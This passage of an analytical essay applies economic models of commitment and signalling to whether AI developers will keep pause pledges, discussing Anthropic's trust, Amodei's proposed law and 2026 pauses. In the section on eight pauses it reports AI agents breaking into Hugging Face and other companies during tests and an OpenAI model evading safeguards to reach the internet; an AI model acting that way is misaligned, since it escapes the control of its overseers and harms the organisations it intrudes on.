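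The Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to Rogoff's central banker. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, so they don't personally benefit from most of G. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board.

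But the trustees choose directors and don't decide on training runs. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust directly fills three of the board's seven seats, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. If the other six directors split evenly over a pause, the seventh would have the deciding vote, and the founders would probably have had a say in choosing that director.

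Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Rogoff's remedy depends on that distinction, because a trustee who owns no shares may still think the danger is small. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the filing describes some of the company's arrangements for the distant future as meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A commitment device is supposed to remove such flexibility, even though keeping it may be wise.

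### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-like access mainly affect B, the loss the developer expects from breaking its pledge. A developer loses trust only if someone notices the breach, so if outsiders would notice half the time, a loss of 10 becomes an expected loss of 5. Good evaluators could bring that back to nearly 10, but the pledge in the example needs 45. They would help much more if a contract or law imposed the rest, because a court can punish a breach only if someone can prove it.

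Anthropic promised evaluators employee-like access in September, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz writes that both companies have since given evaluators less than that, partly to protect their intellectual property. A developer can weaken this arrangement without announcing it, by showing evaluators less. Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators whom the developer neither pays nor supervises. They note that bank supervision also began as an agreement among banks before legislators made it binding.

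### Amodei's proposed law

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to bind all the American frontier developers. He had welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises by large AI companies, but argued that a single company going back on its word could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In June he had already called for an agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. The new proposal also covers training and internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that nevertheless sets out the plan in detail, lists five parts:

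- Developers assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer admits evaluators with employee-like access.
- Developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
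- An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and blocks training or deployment of any model that lacks them, even if the danger isn't imminent.

The plan combines the economists' three remedies. The waiting period is a fixed rule, the agency is a delegate, and the exemption for safety research is an escape clause. The law would raise B, because a developer that did not stop would face legal penalties or have its model blocked. It would also lower G, because close rivals would have to stop too, so the developer would not risk losing first place. As with a long lead in the earlier example, G would fall from 60 to 20, and the developer would keep its pledge without any extra penalty.

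The waiting period would limit how often a new model can help build its successor. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four new models a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is weaker than either. The proposed wait also doesn't limit how much better each model may be than the last. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

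A developer can't amend a law as it can its own policy, but it can lobby for a weaker one. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also quoted by Common Dreams, likes much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block models only when they threaten imminent catastrophe. A developer can also comply with a law formally while following a different policy in practice. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and uses another "for real".

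No statute yet binds AI developers to their pledges. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but a reader of its blog replied that no existing law allows this. Amodei wrote in June that legislation "moves very slowly" compared with AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If Congress takes two years to pass a law, the temptation to break a pledge may peak before the law binds anyone.

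### An agreement among rivals

Rivals could also lower each other's G by agreeing to pause together. The arithmetic and its limit are the same as for a law. If the loss from the delay itself rises from 20 to 40, continuing is worth 40 − 15 − 10 = 15 even though every rival has stopped. The agreement then also needs a penalty, though a much smaller one than the 55 or more that a lone developer would need.

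Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme in which one auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. Each developer's contract would let the auditor notify the others of a failure. All of them would then stop training and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already released, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett also pass on advice that developers reduce G in advance by planning other uses for chips a pause would leave idle and by not promising release dates.

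Companies that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Alaga and Schuett think an auditor acting as a go-between might avoid some of this trouble, and a law requiring the pause would remove most of it. A developer can leave a voluntary agreement or secretly break it, and checks for violations have to become faster as a pause lengthens. A developer still has some reason to stay, because if it leaves, the others will resume and G will return to its old level.

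### Objections to binding

A binding rule may stop development that poses little danger. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared fake news and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that the model now looks primitive, and argues that because earlier alarms proved false, we should demand evidence for new ones. If a law had frozen AI at GPT-2's level, people would have lost a great deal for very little safety.

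A rule can change as the regulator learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proves that when a regulator is unsure what a company knows, the best policy includes a hard quota that tightens or loosens with the regulator's own beliefs. Unlike with an ordinary escape clause, the developer doesn't decide when to loosen the quota. A mistaken waiting period also does less harm than a mistaken ban, because a developer whose model turns out to be harmless has lost only a few months.

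A developer that binds itself may also help rivals that don't. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker, and it presumably would not have stopped if Anthropic had. Hot Air objects that even a federal law would bind only American developers, and notes that a Chinese model published on 4 November ranks 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

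This counts against an open-ended promise by one company, but much less against a short pause that doesn't use up its lead, or a longer one that ends if an independent body finds that a careless rival has caught up. It is also a weaker objection to a law, because the closest rivals are American and the delay expected from a waiting period is much shorter than their lead over China. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports. InfoCom reports that he expects them to preserve the American lead and give companies room to be more careful.

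Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June proposal covered only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but established companies would still have more influence over how officials write the rules.

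A harder objection to answer is that regulators are also subject to time inconsistency. By the time an agency has to block a model, companies will have built the data centres and investors will have bought the shares, much as people had built houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. The government will then have its own reasons to let training continue, including tax revenue and competition with China. President Trump has already argued for milder rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Lohmann's model suggests that politicians might never need to overrule the agency openly, because an agency that expects to be overruled will give way first. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure.

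*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and a regulator that wants the best worst-case guarantee. In this model, a cap on how fast the company may scale up, adjusted as information arrives, provides that guarantee. It is also the only such policy that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator will still want to apply it later and so needs no commitment device. That is a strong reason to prefer a speed limit to a promise of a future ban. However, the result assumes that the regulator's aim never changes, so a new government with different priorities could still abandon the cap.

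Amodei's plan leaves some power outside the federal agency. States could pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI could still sue a company that had obeyed all the rules. State laws and lawsuits would matter most if the agency yielded to pressure, though lawsuits come too late for the worst disasters.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a different criticism, also reported by Common Dreams. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so an agency that judges models one by one may end up giving unsafe companies its approval. The waiting period is less exposed to this problem because it applies to every significantly more capable model, whatever the tests find. But officials would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable, and developers would have a reason to describe each new one as a small improvement.

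## What behaviour would show that a pledge will hold

No law or contract yet makes a frontier developer keep a pause pledge, so outsiders must judge by each company's behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back finished models, interrupted training and put off new work for safety reasons, and both called this a serious sacrifice. A company that stopped in August looks more likely to stop when its pledge requires it, but this evidence is weaker if a company that will eventually break its pledge would have stopped in August too.

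### Signals that a breaker would avoid

Economists call this a signalling problem. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others 1, and that a year of study takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for a less able worker but only 0.5 for an able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for a year and a half, and 1 to everyone else. Able workers study, because 2 − 0.75 is more than 1, and the others don't, because 2 − 1.5 is less than 1. Employers can then pick out the able workers even if the course teaches nothing. If study took everybody the same effort, everybody would make the same choice, so the signal works only because study is harder for the less able.

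Applied to pledges, a costly signal is an act that a developer would be willing to take if it will keep its pledge, but not if it will break it. The invented developer in the worked example is a breaker, because it intends to continue at the threshold. Being believed is worth 40 to it, since it receives 50 in advance and loses 10 later. A keeper that is identical except that it puts its own risk at 55 instead of 15 would pause at the threshold, since continuing would be worth 60 − 55 − 10 = −5. Pausing gives up only 5, so being believed is worth 45 to the keeper. If a gift of 20 to a safety charity would win trust, both developers would make it, so spending money is not enough by itself. Only a gift of between 40 and 45 would deter the breaker but not the keeper.

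A pause is a better signal than a gift because a developer that takes the danger seriously loses less by stopping. Suppose two companies, one that would break its pledge and one that would keep it, could each take a long pause before the threshold, giving up 60 in income. The breaker thinks the reduction in risk would be worth 15 to it, so its net loss is 45, which is more than trust is worth to it. The keeper thinks the reduction would be worth 30, so its net loss is only 30, and it takes the pause. If the pause were a third as large, the breaker would lose 15 and the keeper 10, and both would take it. An early pause separates the two companies only if the breaker would lose about as much from it as from keeping the pledge.

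James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways governments show resolve. A government sinks costs when it mobilises troops, because it pays for the mobilisation whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat, because its citizens will punish it if it backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

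A developer that pauses early sinks a cost, and one that adds a penalty for breaking its pledge ties its hands. Keepers should prefer tying their hands, because they never incur the penalty. In the example, an extra penalty of 35 for breaking the pledge leaves the keeper's payoff unchanged and removes the breaker's whole advantage from continuing. A chief executive's public statements tie a company's hands a little, but only if they are exact enough for people to recognise a breach.

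### Why good conduct can last until the end

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson explained why a long record of consistent behaviour can prove very little. In their model, a chain store has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop, and if it does, the chain decides whether to start a price war. An ordinary chain loses money in a price war and would rather share the market, but a few chains like price wars. The rivals don't know which kind they face.

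Suppose the rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain is tough, and that a rival which opens a shop gains 0.5 if the chain shares the market and loses 0.5 if it fights. Even an ordinary chain would fight in the early towns, because rivals in later towns are watching. The rivals know this, and with these numbers they stay out until only three towns are left, whether the chain started with 20 towns or 200. Then a rival opens a shop, and an ordinary chain fights it only one time in three. If the chain does fight, the remaining rivals raise their estimate of the chance that it is tough from 10 to 25 per cent.

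After 17 quiet towns out of 20, the rivals still think there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain is tough, as they did at the start. Both kinds of chain would have behaved the same way up to then, so the record doesn't help the rivals tell which kind they face.

For an AI developer, the last town would be the point after which other people's trust no longer matters much to it. Automated AI research could be that point if a developer expects it to provide an enormous lead and to replace many of the staff who might resign in protest. But developers plan to keep selling products after that point, so they will still need customers, investors and the goodwill of governments. If no round is clearly the last, a developer has reason to protect its reputation for longer. Kreps and Wilson's result is therefore most worrying when a developer's leaders think that whoever automates research first will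 win outright.

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) also varies the stakes. In its model, a listener depends on an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy can give good advice on small decisions and mislead on a big one. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 by lying on each of three small decisions and 10 by lying on a fourth, and that nobody will listen after the first lie. The enemy then tells the truth three times and lies the fourth. In Sobel's full model, the listener anticipates this and the enemy sometimes lies early, so honest advice does build some trust. It builds the most when an enemy would have gained a lot by lying.

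The gain from continuing probably rises towards the threshold, which puts AI developers in the situation Sobel describes. A developer that would break its pledge at the threshold still has good reason to behave well in earlier years, while it gives up little by doing so. Good behaviour becomes more valuable to it as the threshold approaches, because lawmakers are then deciding whether they need a law.

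### How far a pause should change someone's mind

A pause is stronger evidence that a developer will keep its pledge when it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer will keep its pledge. Out of 100 such developers, 30 would keep their pledges (keepers) and 70 would break them (breakers). If 90 per cent of keepers and 70 per cent of breakers would take a pause that requires little sacrifice, 27 keepers and 49 breakers would take it. The chance that a developer taking this pause is a keeper is therefore 27 out of 76, or about 36 per cent. If 80 per cent of keepers but only 10 per cent of breakers would take a pause that requires a large sacrifice, 24 keepers and 7 breakers would take it, and the chance is 24 out of 31, or about 77 per cent.

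| Kind of pause | Keepers who take it | Breakers who take it | Chance of a keeper if it pauses | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| Very costly | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

These percentages are invented. Someone who starts from 60 per cent would end at about 66 or 92 per cent, but the starting point matters less than the ratio between the third column and the second. It is usually easy to judge whether a keeper would have paused, but hard to estimate how many breakers would have done the same.

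When a pause requires little sacrifice, outsiders learn more if a developer skips it than if the developer takes it. Taking one raises their estimate that the pledge will hold by less than 6 points, while skipping one lowers it by about 17. These pauses help identify the least reliable developers, but even a long series of them is weak evidence that a pledge will hold. If each were independent evidence, a little over eight would be worth as much as one pause that required a very large sacrifice. They aren't independent, because a developer that would break its pledge but takes an easy pause to look good will do so again the next time.

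### Five tests

A pause is stronger evidence when a breaker would be less likely to take it. That suggests five things to check:

1. The pause costs the developer a lot compared with what it would gain by continuing.
2. Rivals keep advancing in the meantime.
3. Outsiders can verify when the pause starts and ends.
4. The developer fixed the trigger beforehand.
5. The developer gives up some of its discretion.

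For a sacrifice to show that a developer will keep its pledge, it must be large relative to what the developer stands to earn at the threshold, because a developer that plans to break its pledge would still make a small sacrifice to be trusted. A billion dollars is a small sacrifice for a developer that expects to gain hundreds of billions by being believed.

A developer risks much less by stopping if its rivals have stopped too. In the earlier example, the gain from continuing fell from 60 to 20 when nobody could overtake the developer. A developer that pauses while rivals release better models puts its position at risk, as its pledge will eventually require.

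Outside verification matters because announcing a pause is much easier than taking one. Suppose, as before, that only 10 per cent of breakers would take a very costly pause, but that another 40 per cent would announce one and quietly carry on. The developers announcing a pause would then include 24 keepers and 35 breakers. Outsiders who couldn't tell which pauses were real would put the chance that such a developer is a keeper at 41 per cent, instead of the 77 per cent they would reach if they could verify the pause.

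Fixing the trigger for a pause in advance stops a developer from choosing a convenient moment to pause. Pausing might set it back 15 times as much in a month when everything is ready as in a month when it is waiting for new chips anyway. If a developer that would break its pledge can choose when to pause, it will pause while waiting for chips and get the same credit. A fixed trigger also gives outsiders a chance to notice when the developer should have paused and didn't.

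A developer that can resume whenever it likes can end its pause as soon as the losses become large. If it resumes after six weeks, outsiders learn that it was willing to accept six weeks of losses. A developer that lets somebody else decide when it may resume can't predict or limit its losses, and one that wasn't going to keep its pledge would be very reluctant to give up that control.

### Eight pauses and delays

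The pauses and delays of 2026 differed a lot in what stopped and why.

| When | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | Too dangerous for the public |
| Summer, for two weeks | OpenAI | Some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic | Riskier training and some hacking tests | Claude's break-ins during tests |
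| September, length not stated | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's escape to the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
| Before 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one | Weak protection against misuse and a need for better monitoring |
| November to January or later | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Security and alignment |
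| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days | Prevention of full recursive self-improvement |

Three of the eight followed incidents in which AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the summer's training pauses. OpenAI stopped after several of its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic stopped after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause began after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI shelved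 GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason, after its researchers raised concerns about what the model might do without permission.

A pause after an incident is poor evidence that a pledge will hold. An incident temporarily raises the developer's own risk, because another one soon afterwards would be very hard to excuse. If that risk rises from 15 to 55 for a few weeks, continuing is worth −5 even to a breaker, so it pauses too. If 95 per cent of keepers and 85 per cent of breakers would pause, seeing a pause raises the estimated chance that the developer is a keeper from 30 to about 32 per cent.

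Staff may also have pushed the companies to pause. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way of slowing frontier development. According to Nolan, some people in the industry thought the summer pauses were a direct result. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours, which required almost no sacrifice. The signatures may matter more in the long run, since employees who have publicly asked for restraint are more likely to leave if their company abandons it, and losing them would be part of the harm a company suffers by breaking a pledge.

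OpenAI's two pauses also show why it matters who decides when a pause ends. OpenAI itself decided when to resume after the summer pause, and within weeks another model got past its safeguards. The September incident may have had a different cause, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too early. But an outsider with the power to extend the first pause might have found the weakness.

None of the eight measures was a pause at an AI research threshold. Anthropic's delay of its next model came closest in time, because it was under way when the company declared on 10 November that it had reached its threshold. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus on 26 October. It said the delay was for better security and alignment, and its policy didn't require a delay. The 14-day rule came closest in purpose, because it was the only measure aimed at AI that improves its own successors.

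Someone who believes that Anthropic's intentions matter more than its wording can still fairly count the training delay in its favour. Anthropic's old policy had promised a pause if protections lagged behind models, and the company did roughly that at about the time its models crossed the threshold, though it had already dropped the promise. But under the old policy outsiders could have compared the protections with a published standard, while Anthropic alone sets the standard for this delay.

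### How the pauses do on the five tests

The table leaves out Anthropic's summer pause, which resembles OpenAI's, and its hold on new releases, because little is known about when that began.

| Pause or delay | Large cost? | Rivals advancing? | Dates verifiable? | Trigger fixed beforehand? | Discretion given up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back | Probably the largest | Yes | End only | None announced | No |
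| OpenAI, summer | Probably small | Less than usual | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, September | Unknown | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Unknown | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | Disputed | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 14-day rule | Small | Yes | Not yet | Yes | No |

Holding back Mythos seems to have been the biggest sacrifice among these decisions. TechTrenches quotes a post from October in which Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and he published it months afterwards. Holding back a release also leaves a company free to use the model in its own research.

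Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how big a sacrifice the training delay is because he compares it with Anthropic's lead, while the group looks at when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A developer tempted to break its pledge would care about both. Losing its place at the front could be a serious loss for Anthropic, even though the delay hardly slows the arrival of dangerous AI. But Anthropic may keep most of its place if the rest of the research continues.

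Anthropic also reassigned staff when it delayed its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that push the frontier forward to safety-related projects. Mowshowitz puts the company's September headcount at about 5,300, so around 2 per cent of the staff moved, though certainly a larger share of its researchers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is also setting up new computing systems that should make its models harder to steal.

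Anthropic gave something up by taking these measures, but it continued to sell new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The essay of 30 November also covered the hold on general releases, which CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats as one measure with the training delay, although they are separate. Anthropic gives up current income by holding releases, whereas the training delay postpones a model that customers wouldn't have seen for some time.

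OpenAI gave no figure for how far its September pause set it back against competitors. It probably lost some ground, since it stopped both training and evaluation of its best models. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would also have brought in revenue. But OpenAI still had the previous Astra model to sell, and Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic's prospectus, was already looking ahead to version 6.2. A company loses much less by shelving one model if a successor is almost ready.

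Rivals advanced during Anthropic's delay. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its four autumn releases, on 18 November. Google says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google also disclosed that month that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, so Google too had an incident to respond to. The summer pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI probably overlapped, which made each less risky for the company taking it.

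Releases are the easiest to verify, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but training happens in private. As TechTrenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day training starts. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model to strengthen safeguards against theft. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so even TechTrenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

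The prospectus confirms less than it appears to. It says the delay lasted more than a month but gives no dates that anyone could check. It mentions theft of the model but not alignment, which Amodei added in November. It may describe a different delay, though the timing suggests it is the same one.

Embedded evaluators could solve much of this problem. Anthropic has brought METR, SecureBio and Accenture into the company, and any of them could confirm when training began. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time, despite what it calls the "competitive sensitivity" of the figures. If it kept publishing them, a long pause should eventually appear as a flat stretch. A pause of a few weeks probably wouldn't, because the figures change only when there is a new model to measure.

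Neither company had announced in advance what would make it stop, and Business Standard notes that neither has clearly defined the point at which a system becomes too capable to deploy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down, which combines the third and fourth tests. OpenAI now has a fixed trigger on a small scale. Its new monitoring tools alert the safety team within 30 minutes to worrying behaviour by a model and pause the activity automatically if the team can't resolve the alert in that time. But this stops an activity only for as long as one problem lasts, while a pause pledge would have to stop a whole research programme.

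No developer has given up any discretion. Anthropic will begin training in January if it is satisfied with its own progress, and will wait longer if it isn't. OpenAI decided alone when to stop and when to resume. A public promise does constrain a company slightly, since Anthropic would look foolish if it started in January with the security work unfinished, but only if someone inside leaked that.

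### The 14-day rule

The 14-day rule is the only measure with both a trigger and a length set in advance. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and a first small step.

The rule would cause little delay because researchers would keep using the best model they have already cleared, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that following the rule throughout a rapid acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's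 model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days. This exceeds the AI Futures model's figure, mainly because he generously assumed that research stands still during each wait, but he was still appalled. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure.

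Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, but he has adopted a 14-day wait for Anthropic. Gould and Bostock calculate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, so Anthropic is taking on alone less than a third of the delay he recommends for everyone. A company sincerely willing to slow down with others but afraid to do so alone would behave this way, but so would one that would break its pledge and wanted credit for little sacrifice.

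Outsiders can't yet check that Anthropic keeps the rule. TechTrenches objects that Amodei doesn't promise to log which jobs used the new model or to publish such a log. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety research, a line that is often hard to draw honestly. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it. If evaluators did, the rule would mainly catch bad behaviour, because a 14-day wait is easy to keep. Keeping it would prove little, but a company that broke it would seem very unlikely to keep a promise to wait a year.

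### What critics and defenders make of it

Critics say Anthropic gets good publicity for delays it can easily afford. TechTrenches observes that each of the company's public warnings this year has come close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus plays down to investors the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety, while Amodei's essays emphasise it. Making such a promise to investors would be expensive, so a clear statement to them would be stronger evidence than any number of essays.

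The rise in Anthropic's share price gives the critics only weak support. The shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a delay makes a company's owners richer, a developer that would break its pledge would delay too. But the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. The rise was worth roughly $260 billion at the valuation Anthropic set when it listed, far more than a six-week change to one training run could plausibly add or subtract. Investors also already knew about a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported it from the prospectus on the day trading began, so the share price probably reflected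 it by the end of the month.

Defenders point to the pattern over the whole year. Anthropic held back a leading model for months, stopped riskier training for weeks and then delayed its next model without an incident forcing it to. That last delay answers a complaint many people made in the summer. Nolan quotes Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcoming the pauses but adding "next time let's do it proactively". Under Amodei's theory of the Race to the Top, these measures can also do more than prove Anthropic's sincerity. Even a delay that barely slows Anthropic can be worthwhile if showing that it is possible makes it easier for competitors to copy. Lifland thinks the measures are far too weak but still considers the 14-day rule useful practice for longer waits.

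Critics and defenders mostly agree about what happened but differ on how many breakers would have done the same. A critic might think that 90 per cent of keepers and 85 per cent of breakers would have delayed a training run by six weeks in Anthropic's position. If the critic had put the chance that Anthropic is a keeper at 30 per cent, the delay would raise it to 31. A defender who also started at 30 per cent might think that only 80 per cent of keepers and 30 per cent of breakers would have delayed while Google was releasing new models, and would end at 53. The available evidence is closer to the critic's figures for the 14-day rule, and probably closer to the defender's for Mythos. It is hard to say whose figures better fit the training delay without knowing how much of Anthropic's research slowed down.

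Some people want a signal that nobody could dismiss. Häggström supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), under which Anthropic and OpenAI would stop. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied in its defence. Häggström makes a moral case that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. A full stop would certainly be enough of a sacrifice, but it would not be a signal about whether the developer will keep its pledge, because stopping is what the pledge requires.

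### What early conduct cannot show

Even if a developer passed all five tests a year before the threshold, outsiders would not know how strong the temptation to break the pledge would be at the threshold, when it may be several times larger, or who would be in charge by then. A costly pause is evidence about the leaders who chose it, so if the founders pause and then leave, outsiders still know very little about their successors.

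A developer's leaders may also be wrong about whether they will keep their pledge. Signals work by revealing what a company privately knows, such as how seriously it takes the danger. But the leaders of a time-inconsistent developer may sincerely expect to stop, and may therefore accept a pause that requires a very large sacrifice. They would act just like the leaders of a developer that will keep its pledge, because at that point both hold the same beliefs. They would learn only at the threshold that they are unwilling to stop.

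Conduct at the threshold is therefore much stronger evidence, and Anthropic has declared that it has reached the threshold. Its decision in January will be one of the first that outsiders can observe. The table below starts again from 30 per cent and uses invented figures for how often keepers and breakers would behave in each way. The last two rows assume that Anthropic has published its conditions in advance of starting, and that its embedded evaluators have found that it doesn't meet them.

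| What Anthropic does in January | Keepers who would | Breakers who would | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts, saying that it is satisfied | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Waits longer, on its own judgement | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| Waits, after evaluators find that it isn't ready | 90% | 15% | 72% |
| Starts, after evaluators find that it isn't ready | 10% | 85% | 5% |

If Anthropic starts on time and announces that it is satisfied, an observer learns almost nothing, because a company that meant to keep its pledge would do the same if its security work had gone well. Extending the pause while Google and OpenAI are releasing new models would be much better evidence, although Anthropic would still have chosen the length. The outcomes in the last two rows are the most informative, but they are possible only if Anthropic publishes its conditions and agrees to let evaluators report on them before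 it knows what they will find. A company that expected to start regardless of the findings would have good reason to refuse, so agreeing would be some evidence that the pledge will hold.

The length of an extension would matter too. Six more weeks would still be less than the few months that usually separate American developers. It would be stronger evidence if the evaluators kept saying no and Anthropic was still waiting after a rival had clearly passed it, because few developers that would end up breaking their pledge would have waited that long.
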